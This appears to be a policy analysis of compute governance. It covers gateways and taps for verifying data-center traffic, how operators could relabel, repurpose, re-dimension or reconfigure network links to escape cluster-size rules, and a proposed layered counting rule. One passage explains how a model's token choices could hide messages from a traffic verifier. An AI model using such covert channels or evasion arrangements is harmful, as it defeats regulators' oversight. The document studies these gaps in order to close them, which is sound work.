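*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could contain a hidden message, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule so the operator cannot encode information in their timing. It then hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

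The operator keeps the contents of the traffic. Later, the verifier selects some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where rerunning the declared work shows whether it produces the same data. Because the operator cannot predict the selection, a small sample is enough. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there is. Sampling works less well for hidden cables, because far less than 0.1% of the ports is enough to join two halves of a cluster.

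Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side built. Passive splitters let the operator confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and let the verifier confirm that the gateway cleaned the packets correctly. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that replace the header fields. With device attestation, by contrast, the verifier has to trust the device's maker. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique sufficient to assure a chip against a highly capable attacker.

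Under a rule about clusters, the gateway could support a claim that two sites don't train together. It would not show anything about the links inside either site, so a regulator would have to treat each site as one cluster or find other evidence for dividing it. The design also assumes that someone physically monitors the facility to make sure no traffic bypasses the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built it, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

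The largest remaining leak is in the model's output. A language model usually has several acceptable next words, and its operator could choose among them to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would escape detection. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that adds up to 40 Mb/s, enough to send a 1 TB model in under three days.

This leak is too slow for ordinary training between sites, because a 2 TB exchange would take more than four days. With hundredfold compression, it would take about 67 minutes, which low-communication training might tolerate. But the 40 Mb/s figure assumes that all 200,000 GPUs are busy with inference, so none would be free to train. A site that used half its GPUs for training could leak at most half as much. The design doesn't limit hidden messages entering the site.

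*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that a leak of a few kilobits per second is useless for synchronous data-parallel training. At 5 kb/s, transferring a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years. A verifier therefore doesn't need to close unconventional channels, such as signals sent over power lines, if each one is slow enough.

The gateway suits sites that exchange mostly text with users, but it would be impractical on a link built for training across sites. At 400 Tb/s, the top capacity of Microsoft's network between AI data centers, the operator would have to store more than four million terabytes for every day of full use. However, an operator with such a link would have little reason to claim that the sites were separate.

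Cankaya and colleagues leave taps on the back-end network for later work. Such taps would be more informative because they could capture the data that accelerators exchange during training, but they would have to handle far more traffic. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether existing hardware could keep up with a 400 Gb/s link. A server with a 32-core processor could keep up if packets were at least 1,500 bytes. A BlueField-3 card reached only about 162 Gb/s because it had to move the data through its memory twice.

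One such server per link would take up an enormous amount of space in a large data center. Amodo Design concludes that systems with more than 10,000 links will probably need specialized chips. NVIDIA's latest back-end ports are also twice as fast as the link in the test.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that front-end taps would add less than 0.01% to the cost of a data center, and back-end taps about 0.2–1.5%, even if they recorded only samples of the traffic. Back-end links might also need amplifiers, because splitting the light could leave the signal too weak. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* still makes taps the default source of evidence, with random checks of the records to keep the work manageable.

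To check an operator's claim that it has divided a hall into two separate halves, a verifier could measure the traffic between them by tapping only the links that connect them, rather than the whole back-end network. If the claim is true, there should be few of these links. Inspectors would still have to establish that no other links connect the halves.

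## How could links be relabelled or repurposed to escape a rule?

An operator can keep links out of a rule's count without hiding them from inspectors. It can change a link's name (relabelling), its use (repurposing) or the figure that the rule measures (re-dimensioning), or it can change the network after an inspection (reconfiguration).

There is little record of anyone doing this with data-center links, and there appears to be no public case of an operator disguising links to report a smaller cluster. This lack of cases is weak reassurance, because the 2023 executive order was in force for less than 15 months and few companies had clusters near its threshold. The clearest documented case involves chips that NVIDIA legally designed, the A800 and H800, to stay under the US limit of 600 GB/s. O'Gara and colleagues also mention customers who connected large numbers of gaming GPUs for AI training,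 in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service.

The arrangements themselves are well documented, because operators use them openly for ordinary reasons:

| Type | Arrangement | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | back-end link declared as storage or inter-site capacity | Google's Jupiter network serves storage and also joins sites for training |
| Relabelling | scale-up domain declared as one machine | vendors describe their systems this way |
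| Relabelling | one fabric declared as several | DeepSeek's eight network planes |
| Repurposing | another network carries gradients | Fire-Flyer 2 had one network for training and storage |
| Repurposing | traffic passes through host processors | Fire-Flyer 2's CPUs added up gradients |
| Repurposing | a few devices join two clusters | one pair of hosts joined Fire-Flyer 2's two zones |
| Re-dimensioning | many slow links replace a fast one | OpenAI's eight-plane networks |
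| Re-dimensioning | speed set below a threshold | operators match ports to slower equipment |
| Reconfiguration | network changes after inspection | Google regroups its TPU pods in milliseconds |

Only reduced speeds are documented as a response to a rule, and only for chips. The other arrangements are merely possible ways around one.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a prohibited training run take at least 100 times as long. But most of these arrangements would slow training by only a few percent, and some save money, so a rule can't rely on their being too slow or expensive to use. It also can't ban them without hurting honest operators, so it has to define clusters in a way that keeps the arrangements from changing the count.

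### Relabelling

Vendors already have two names for links between sites. 1Finity (2026), a maker of optical network equipment, uses "scale across" for links that extend back-end networks, including for training, and "data center interconnect" for links that serve disaster recovery, storage replication and the movement of workloads. Both kinds of link can join the same two buildings. If a rule counted scale-across links and exempted data center interconnect, an operator could shrink its reported cluster by declaring the former as the latter. Relabelling would not slow the links or cost money, but the operator would risk a penalty for a false declaration.

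A rule can avoid the relabelling problem by counting any path that can carry data from one accelerator's memory to another's, whatever the operator calls it. The evidence would be a list of every channel, with its capacity and the equipment at both ends. An operator who wanted an exemption for a storage link would have to show that something other than the label prevents it from carrying gradients.

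Declaring a scale-up domain as one machine also takes no effort, and vendors do it in good faith. It doesn't affect a rule that counts every accelerator in the domain, and operators can easily supply that count. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) describes software that, at startup, records each NVLink domain's identity and number of GPUs. A regulator could ask for the same list, but could rely on it only if the devices signed it.

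Some networks look like several separate ones. In the multi-plane NVIDIA design that Khashab and colleagues describe, passive optical boxes distribute each card's connections among the planes. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has a rail-only layout, which needs fewer switches but slows training slightly if the software sends much traffic between rails. Operators already choose such layouts to save money or improve reliability, so declaring each plane or rail a separate network would cost them nothing extra.

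A rule can close this loophole by treating two fabrics as separate only if no device has a port in both, or if the operator can prove a limit on what passes through the shared devices. Eight planes that meet in the same hosts would then count as one network, and inspectors could refute a claim that two planes are separate by finding one host with ports in both.

### Repurposing

The AMD cluster also has a second, physically separate network for training data, checkpoints and management, which gives each host about 200 Gb/s to the storage system. Suppose an operator split the training network of a similar cluster in two, and the second network offered the same speed between hosts as it does to storage. Sixteen hosts on each side could then use it to exchange the gradients of a 100-billion-parameter model in half a second, which would lengthen a ten-second step by 5%. The operator would need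 no new equipment, and the second network's label would have been accurate until it started carrying gradients.

A rule can close this gap by classifying each link by what it can carry, regardless of its purpose or current traffic. The operator could then exclude the second network only by limiting traffic between the two halves with equipment that the operator can't reconfigure alone.

An operator could even repurpose the public internet as training interconnect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models an operator who splits a training run among many small sites, each with an ordinary 100 Mb/s connection and less computing power than 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. With low-communication training, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 34 sites with 16 chips each. The hardware would cost $30.7 million, about three times as much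 as for a run at one site, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained on a single cluster with 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

These figures come from a simulation. Rahman fitted its main efficiency estimates to experiments with up to 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion parameters, but the 34-site run trains a 160-billion-parameter model. The exact cost is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be many times the estimate to deter a well-funded operator.

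Bandwidth strongly affects cost in the simulation, where the same run at 10 Mb/s would cost $2.79 billion. Rahman nevertheless considers bandwidth caps ineffective, because an operator with secret sites can buy a faster internet connection. That objection is convincing for undeclared sites but much weaker for a declared data center, where inspectors can check the limit. No definition of training interconnect can solve the problem of undeclared sites, since counting the internet as interconnect would put almost every accelerator in the world into one cluster. Rahman recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and limiting the memory and computing power of unregistered hardware.

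Cloud customers could also split a run among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold, which *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) calls "compute structuring". Many customers use several providers for innocent reasons, such as price or availability. Regulators could add up each customer's training across providers, but this works only if every provider can recognize training on its own chips.

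O'Gara and colleagues warn that traffic inside a host can bypass a restricted accelerator link by going through the CPU. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* gives a bandwidth of 7.9 to 31.5 GB/s for these PCI Express paths, depending on the route, compared with 900 GB/s for an H100's NVLink. The lower bandwidth would severely slow tensor parallelism but affect data parallelism much less. In the earlier trillion-parameter example, each accelerator sends 6.9 GB per step, which would take 0.2 to 0.9 seconds over these paths and add 2–9% to a ten-second step.

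Every host needs PCI Express for ordinary work, so a rule can't treat PCI Express traffic as suspicious in itself. But if the rule counts chains of links that run through a host, as it must for DeepSeek's planes, sending traffic through the host doesn't change the count. A verifier should measure traffic where it leaves the host, across all network cards, because a meter on the accelerator's own links would miss traffic that takes this route.

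An operator can join two declared clusters through a few devices that belong to both. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if tampering is expensive, this is far cheaper than tampering with every device. As calculated earlier, one compromised host on each side could be enough for a trillion-parameter model. But storage servers, management hosts and routers connect to several clusters for legitimate reasons. A rule can allow them if it limits the total traffic between the clusters. If it limited each device separately, an operator could add more devices, each just below the limit.

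A bridge could also be wireless. Scher and Thiergart note that about 500 Mb/s, a speed similar to a 5G phone's, could be enough for distributed training. At that speed, sending a trillion-parameter model's updates with hundredfold compression would take 320 seconds, which is fast enough if exchanges are 1,000 seconds apart. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

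### Re-dimensioning

Replacing one fast link with several slow ones can bring every port below a threshold without reducing the total bandwidth. It can also make the network cheaper. For a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, Araujo and colleagues calculate that a network that splits each 800 Gb/s card into eight 100 Gb/s ports needs two thirds as many optical components and three fifths as many switches as a conventional three-layer network.

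A low port speed is no evidence of evasion, because such networks are now common at the frontier. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that all the company's largest GB200 supercomputers, including those in Abilene, Texas, and at Microsoft's Fairwater sites, run the protocol designed for these networks. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) reports that network cards in many large systems have several ports, partly so that they keep working if a port fails. Alibaba's switches can offer 128 ports of 400 Gb/s or 256 of 200 Gb/s.

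The number of ports doesn't matter if the rule measures cut bandwidth across every plane and network. Signed port settings would be evidence for the bandwidth figure once device makers include them in attestation.

Operators can also set a port below its full speed. This slows communication, but it may slow training by a smaller proportion. OpenAI found that when a card with eight ports loses one, its maximum rate falls by an eighth, but the job usually slows by much less. The operator could restore the full speed after the inspection.

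A rule should therefore count the highest speed that the installed hardware supports. An operator could claim a lower speed if the hardware enforced it, or if signed firmware enforced it and the device blocked older versions without the limit. This would burden operators who run ports slowly to match older equipment, but they would need to prove the limit only if the higher speed changed the size of their cluster under the rule.

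The same problem affects thresholds on computing power. In Rahman's figures, 50 A100s have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but 4,000 GB of memory instead of 1,280 GB. A site using A100s can hold a model about three times as large while staying below the same computing limit. Older chips are also a normal choice for buyers with small budgets. Rahman proposes adding a second threshold for memory.

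Regulators don't need to pursue every small discrepancy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, and that small differences in training compute tend to produce small differences in performance. An operator therefore gains little by understating a cluster's size by 2%, but could escape the rule entirely by reporting one cluster as eight.

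### Reconfiguration

An inspection shows only how the network was configured that day. Soon afterwards, the operator can regroup the accelerators with optical circuit switches, and an administrator can remove a software partition by changing a setting. Neither change has a noticeable cost if the equipment is already in place, and operators routinely make both to set up new jobs and work around failures.

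Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that limits in networking equipment are easy to reverse. They propose random inspections, cameras and supply-chain checks to make sure approved slow cables aren't secretly fast ones. They also suggest equipment with a physical switch between a slow setting, such as 1 Mb/s, and a normal one of 400 Gb/s. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or on camera.

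Operators would still need the fast setting sometimes, because loading Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing it briefly, for example once every 48 hours. This exception seems tolerable if it stays short, because two pods that exchanged updates only once every 48 hours would run 17,280 ten-second steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test. If the fast setting lasted an hour, the pods could train together normally about 2% of the time. Allowing only incoming data would prevent even that, since a pod doesn't need to send much back to load a model.

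Continuous monitoring would catch changes between inspections, but it can't raise an alarm every time a link changes state. OpenAI's training networks have millions of links, and several can fail and recover every minute. Alarms would be more useful if they went off only when a port reported a new neighbor or the total capacity between two declared clusters increased.

Some operators already collect most of the necessary data. In the clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe, software on the hosts probes every link every millisecond. The sender writes each packet's route into its address, and the switches follow forwarding tables that almost never change after installation. A verifier could take a signed hash of each table and ask the operator to explain any difference. But the probing software runs on the operator's hosts, so the verifier would have to attest that software too. The software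 also can't find links left out of the operator's map.

The rule can remove much of the incentive to reconfigure by counting whole clusters, like scale-up domains, at the largest size the installed equipment allows by default. Changing a setting would then gain the operator nothing. To get a lower count, the operator would have to make the partition hard to reverse, for example by removing the optical modules and sealing the ports, and give notice before reconnecting anything. The drawback for the operator is that it could no longer combine the two halves for an occasional large job.

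## Which links should a rule count?

A rule that counts links by what they can carry is the hardest to evade by relabelling or repurposing them, but it may also count accelerators that never train together. A hypothetical site shows how this rule compares with simpler ones.

### Two buildings, one link and a cloud hall

Suppose an operator has two buildings, each with 300 racks of 72 accelerators. Each building has 21,600 accelerators, and each accelerator performs 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. One building reaches 5.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, and the two together reach 1.08 × 10<sup>20</sup>. A rule with a threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second therefore covers this operator only if the buildings count as one cluster.

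Each accelerator has 800 Gb/s of back-end bandwidth over RoCE Ethernet, and each host of four accelerators has one 400 Gb/s front-end port. The operator declares 100 Tb/s of inter-site capacity, from 125 optical channels of 800 Gb/s between the buildings. That is about 4.6 Gb/s for each accelerator in one building.

Real sites look much like this example. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150-megawatt site with five buildings and two separate networks, and compares 400 and 800 Gb/s of back-end bandwidth per GPU. The paper calls all five buildings one "datacenter", a word the 2023 executive order's definition depended on. The example's accelerators are also realistic. Rahman lists a GB200 rack at 1.62 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> per GPU. The example assumes that the rule specifies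 16-bit arithmetic. Such chips are typically twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so each building would then exceed the threshold alone, whether or not the rule counted the link.

Exchanging the gradients of a trillion-parameter model between the two buildings at 100 Tb/s adds 0.16 seconds to a ten-second step, so together they can train almost twice as fast as one. A rule meant to identify the clusters that can train the largest models should treat the two buildings as one cluster.

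Next door is an ordinary cloud hall that many customers rent. Its 200 racks of the same kind hold 14,400 accelerators, which can perform 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. A single 400 Gb/s link connects its front-end to that of the first building. The same exchange would take 40 seconds over this link, so a good rule should leave the hall out, because including it would slow ordinary synchronous training.

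### What each rule would count

| Links that count | The two buildings | With the cloud hall attached |
|---|---|---|
| Declared role: scale-up and back-end | two clusters of 21,600, both below the threshold | hall stays separate |
| Protocol: NVLink and InfiniBand | 600 clusters of 72 | 200 more clusters of 72 |
| Protocol: Ethernet as well | one cluster of 43,200, above the threshold | one cluster of 57,600 |
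| Speed: any link over 300 Gb/s, connected transitively | one cluster of 43,200, above the threshold | one cluster of 57,600 |
| Cut bandwidth relative to computing power | one cluster of 43,200, above the threshold | hall stays separate |
| Measured traffic | two clusters until they train together, then one | hall stays separate unless it joins in |

Counting links by their declared role takes the least work, because operators already know what each network is for. But the result depends entirely on the operator's label. If the operator had described the 125 channels as an extension of the back-end, the same equipment would have put the site above the threshold.

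A rule that lists protocols gives the most extreme results. If the list omits Ethernet, the rule misses the back-end network and splits the site into single racks. If the list includes Ethernet, the rule also covers the front-end network, the inter-site link and the cloud hall. A regulator could try to count only Ethernet links that carry RDMA, but the operator can turn RDMA on or off in software.

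The speed test applies the limit in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to each port. It gives the right answer for the two buildings, but only because the channels run at 800 Gb/s and not at 100. It gives the wrong answer for the hall because, under the test, one 400 Gb/s front-end link is enough to join 14,400 rented accelerators to the cluster. Older equipment has the same problem. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard NVIDIA design in which each GPU has a 400 Gb/s card for training traffic and each host has a storage card of up to 400 Gb/s. The design keeps the two networks strictly separate, but a test of port speed cannot distinguish them.

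Measured traffic is the most direct evidence of what the operator is doing. If the buildings trained together with ten-second steps, gradients would cross the link at an average of 1.6 Tb/s each way, less than 2% of its capacity. A monitor would therefore have to look for regular two-way bursts instead of high average traffic. The larger drawback is that a rule based on measured traffic would count the two buildings as one cluster only after joint training had begun, so the regulator would get no advance notice, and the count would change whenever the operator started or stopped a job.

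Taps on the link could record more than the volume of traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that taps log random samples of the data entering and leaving accelerators, but warns that operators may encrypt this data, especially if they use confidential computing. This feature, which NVIDIA requires for GPU attestation, can therefore hide the traffic's contents from a tap. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose treats a company's other sites as the outside world, so the operator would need gateways on this link too. They estimate that a 100 Gb/s link requires processing millions of packets per second, and this link has a thousand times that capacity.

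### How much capacity is enough to join two groups?

Cut bandwidth gives the right answer in both cases, but it needs a threshold, and basing that threshold on the capacity of the back-end network would be a mistake. In the example, each building's accelerators can send 17,280 Tb/s in total, so the inter-site link is oversubscribed by 173:1. Meta's connections between a building and the layer that joins buildings are typically oversubscribed by about 4.5:1, and by 4.98:1 in one of its two network designs. If a regulator used Meta's figures as a guide and counted only links oversubscribed by less than 10:1, or even 100:1, the example link would not count, although it has ample bandwidth for data parallelism.

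It is better to compare the link with the computing power on each side. Suppose two equal buildings split every batch of D tokens between them. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, the standard estimate that Rahman also uses, so each building performs 3 × D operations per parameter in every step. At two bytes per gradient, it also sends 16 bits per parameter. Both amounts are proportional to the number of parameters, so the size of the model cancels out. Joining the buildings stops being worthwhile when the exchange takes as long as each building's computing:

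break-even capacity = 16 × computing power used / (3 × D)

Scher and Thiergart give 40% as an example of the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training uses. With 40% of one building's 5.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and batches of 16 million tokens, as for Llama 3.1, the break-even capacity is 7.2 Tb/s. With batches of 72 million tokens, a trillion-parameter model has ten-second steps and the break-even capacity falls to 1.6 Tb/s. A slower link is enough for larger batches because each step takes longer and exchanges are less frequent.

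A limit of 0.2 Tb/s for every 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second on the smaller side would be low enough for both cases. For one of the buildings, the limit is 1.08 Tb/s. At that speed, synchronous training across the link would be worthwhile only with batches above about 107 million tokens. The 100 Tb/s link is more than 90 times the limit. The cloud hall's limit is 0.72 Tb/s, so its 400 Gb/s link does not count.

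The number is an engineering estimate, and no published proposal gives a final figure. O'Gara and colleagues list the right bandwidth limits and pod sizes among their open questions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also leaves open which clusters to cover and what counts as a data center, because the answers depend on the policy goal, the technology and the risks.

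The formula assumes two sides of similar size, so it is too strict for small groups. A single rack would have a limit of 3.6 Gb/s, which almost any front-end connection exceeds, even though one extra rack adds almost nothing to a large training run. Checking every possible split of 43,200 accelerators would also be impossible. Both problems become manageable if the operator proposes the split. A cloud company would propose its whole hall as one side, and the verifier would only need to calculate the cut bandwidth for that split.

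### The case for a narrow rule

A narrow rule would count only scale-up and back-end links. Its advocates can argue that a legal trigger must be simple enough for everyone to apply the same way. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, consider interconnect bandwidth too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause in AI development. They prefer to count operations and use bandwidth for secondary checks.

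That preference makes sense for limits on the total operations in a training run. But a threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second applies to a cluster, so someone has to decide which accelerators to count together before applying it. Counting every accelerator a company owns would avoid that decision but overstate the capacity of most clusters.

Another argument for a narrow rule is that developers prefer to train at one large site. Epoch AI expected them to expand single data centers to several gigawatts before adopting decentralized training. It also found that training over the internet was growing around 20-fold per year, but thought such projects were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. If these forecasts are right, links between sites are a minor concern.

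The forecast about the internet is plausible, but it has little bearing on two neighboring buildings with a 100 Tb/s link. Google has already trained its largest models across several data centers, and Meta and Microsoft have built networks for the same purpose. The rule could also change developers' preferences. Rahman considers the extra cost of distributed training unattractive today but thinks developers facing regulatory limits might pay it. In the example, avoiding the threshold would cost the operator almost nothing.

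Advocates can also point out that governments have other ways to find large projects. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that cloud companies already collect data on their customers' network traffic, and that large data centers and the fiber between them are hard to hide. These methods work well against secret clusters, but they don't help when the operator declares everything and the rule doesn't count the link. This link also wouldn't require a large construction project, because 100 Tb/s fits on two pairs of fibers with the optics that Meta uses.

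The strongest argument is the harm done by counting too many links. If the rule counted the cloud hall as part of the cluster, the operator would report 1.44 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, a third more than the two buildings have. Under a cap on cluster size, the cloud company might have to disconnect customers who have nothing to do with training. Good enforcement would not fix either problem, because the error is in the definition.

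### The case for a broad rule

A broad rule would count any connection that could carry training traffic. There is evidence that front-end, storage and inter-site links can all do so, and exempting any of them would give operators a reason to move training onto the exempt network. This is a sound argument for counting high-capacity links, but applying it to slow ones would make the rule too broad, since even the internet would count.

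Advocates can reply that slow links are becoming more useful. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports needing about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism in a comparison with a five-billion-parameter model. The method also lets a training run borrow spare accelerators temporarily. In a test with a two-billion-parameter model, intermittently raising the number of accelerator groups from four to sixteen cut training time by 38% compared with using four throughout, and average test scores hardly changed. Groups can also use different types of chips. An operator could therefore add idle accelerators from the cloud hall at night and return them to customers in the morning, even over the 400 Gb/s link.

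These results come from small models, so they are only suggestive for a trillion-parameter run. A broad threshold would still be unworkable. Scher and Thiergart estimated that low-communication training of Llama 3.1 would need 13.1 MB/s each way for a pod of 128 H100s. They set their limit at 1 Mb/s per pod to make that training about 100 times slower. Scaled in proportion to computing power, the limit would be roughly 0.4 Gb/s for a whole building in the example. The cloud hall's link is more than 900 times as fast, so every ordinary site would exceed the limit.

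How broadly a rule should count links depends on whether missing a cluster is worse than counting too many. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, to prevent even one dangerous training run. They chose a threshold of 25 Gb/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident, but low enough to make training across several small sites difficult. The draft also bans splitting up chips to escape the definition. For a treaty of this kind, counting too many clusters is the safer error. A government that only wants a list of the largest training clusters has much less reason to accept overcounting.

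### A layered rule

A layered rule combines the two approaches. Scale-up and back-end links count whatever their speed. All other connections between two groups count if their total capacity exceeds a stated limit, here 0.2 Tb/s per 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second in the smaller group. An operator can exclude a connection above the limit by physically restricting it or accepting monitoring.

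The total has to include paths through storage servers and CPU-only hosts. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of accelerators exchanges parameters with a central synchronizer that runs on CPUs, and the groups normally don't communicate directly with each other. If the rule counted only direct links between accelerators, two buildings could train one model through a synchronizer without any counted connection between them.

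| Change to the example | Result under the layered rule |
|---|---|
| None | one cluster of 43,200, above the threshold |
| The operator declares the back-end as a storage network | the same, because its capacity far exceeds the limit |
| The operator replaces the inter-site link with a thousand 100 Gb/s channels | the same |
| The operator removes all but one of the 800 Gb/s channels | two clusters of 21,600, both below the threshold |
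| The cloud hall joins through one 400 Gb/s link | hall stays separate |
| The cloud hall joins through a hundred such links, or 40 Tb/s | one cluster of 57,600, unless the link is restricted or monitored |

Declared roles still save work, because nobody has to measure a network that the operator admits is a back-end. But an operator gains little by mislabeling a fast link, since the second part of the rule covers it if the first does not. The exception is a back-end link with very low bandwidth, which counts only if the operator labels it correctly. An operator with such a link can remove it or let the site count as one cluster.

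The last row of the table shows the rule's main weakness for cloud companies. Halls on the same campus may well share tens of terabits per second of front-end capacity, in which case the rule would join them by default. To separate them, the company would have to enforce a limit with equipment that it cannot reconfigure alone. This could be expensive, but only companies whose halls together exceed 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would need such a limit.

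Restricting the inter-site link has a drawback too, because it slows large transfers. With one 800 Gb/s channel left, copying a petabyte between the buildings would take 2.8 hours, compared with 80 seconds over the full link. An operator that needs fast backups would probably prefer monitoring.

If monitoring replaces the capacity limit, it must not simply cap average traffic at the same rate. An average of 1.08 Tb/s would allow a 2 TB exchange about every 15 seconds, and each exchange would take only 0.16 seconds at the link's full speed. The buildings could train together with 15-second steps and lose about 1% of their time to these exchanges. For a backup link, limiting traffic in one direction is more promising, because combining updates requires data to flow both ways. The operator could send as much as it liked one way but only a small amount back. This would still allow one building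 to send new parameters to the other for reinforcement learning and receive only text back.

Low-communication training remains the largest gap in the rule. A 2 TB exchange takes 20 seconds over the one remaining 800 Gb/s channel. If the buildings synchronized once every 100 ten-second steps, they would lose only 2% of their time, yet they would count as two clusters. Lowering the limit enough to prevent this would make the rule cover the cloud hall again.

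A condition borrowed from MIRI's draft would cover this case without a lower limit. Accelerators that actually train one model together would count as one cluster, however slow the links between them. Verifying this would be much harder than verifying a link's capacity, and would depend on whistleblowers, records and inspections as well as traffic data. But the arrangement would violate the rule, and the operator's engineers would know that.

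### Who has to prove what

As with partitioned scale-up domains, the operator should have to prove that two groups are separate, because it has the wiring plans and benefits from the lower count.

In most cases, nobody would need to examine any links. An operator would add up the accelerators at its connected sites. If the total were below the threshold, a declaration would be enough, because no cabling arrangement could raise the total. If it were higher, the operator could report everything as one cluster or propose a split. Only a proposed split would require a list of links, evidence of their capacity and an inspection for undeclared links.

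Under the Commerce proposal, companies would have had 30 days after each quarterly notification to answer questions from BIS, according to the Federal Register, and their answers could have included a list of links. MIRI's draft would go further and require each country to update a register of clusters and their interconnects at least every 90 days. It would also require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and a layered rule could require the same notice before an operator reconnects two groups.

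The regulator would carry the burden of proof in other disputes. If it accused an operator of having an undeclared link, it would need evidence from an inspection, a tap or a witness, since no operator can prove beyond doubt that a hidden cable doesn't exist. It would also have to publish the calculation behind the capacity limit so that companies could challenge the assumptions.

When different companies own the two ends of a connection, both should declare it. In the example, the cloud company and the regulator could then both compare the cloud company's list with the operator's. The company that wants the lower count should pay for any limiter or monitoring.

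### How the limits would change

A limit based on computing power adjusts automatically to faster chips. If new accelerators doubled the computing power of both buildings, each training step would take half as long and joint training would need twice the bandwidth, so the permitted capacity could double. The limit does not adjust to larger batches or to training methods that communicate less. If developers showed that a method needed a tenth of the communication at frontier scale without losing quality, the limit would have to fall tenfold.

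The regulator would have to decide how much evidence it needs before lowering the limit. A method that works on a model with nine billion parameters may not work on one with a trillion, and lowering the limit after every promising paper would soon make ordinary links count. Waiting for a public demonstration at full scale would be too slow, because companies might already be using the method in private. A reasonable compromise is to ask large developers to report confidentially how much data they send between sites, and to revise the limit on a fixed schedule.

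Regulators would also need the power to act between scheduled revisions. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend regular reviews by an expert panel, and cite the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's computing thresholds without approval from the full Parliament. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. MIRI has already broadened the draft's definition, which now also covers clusters with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the second threshold Rahman proposed.

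Quick changes to the limit are easier to justify for reporting than for caps. If the limit fell tenfold, an operator with one 800 Gb/s channel between its buildings would have one cluster above the threshold, even though its network hadn't changed. Filing a report within a month would be a minor burden, but under a cap the operator would need time to remove equipment and move customers' work.

Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the computing in training could shift to generating synthetic data, which needs little communication between groups of chips. In that case, no limit on link capacity would separate clusters that train models from clusters that serve users, and regulators would have to rely on counts of chips and records of their use.
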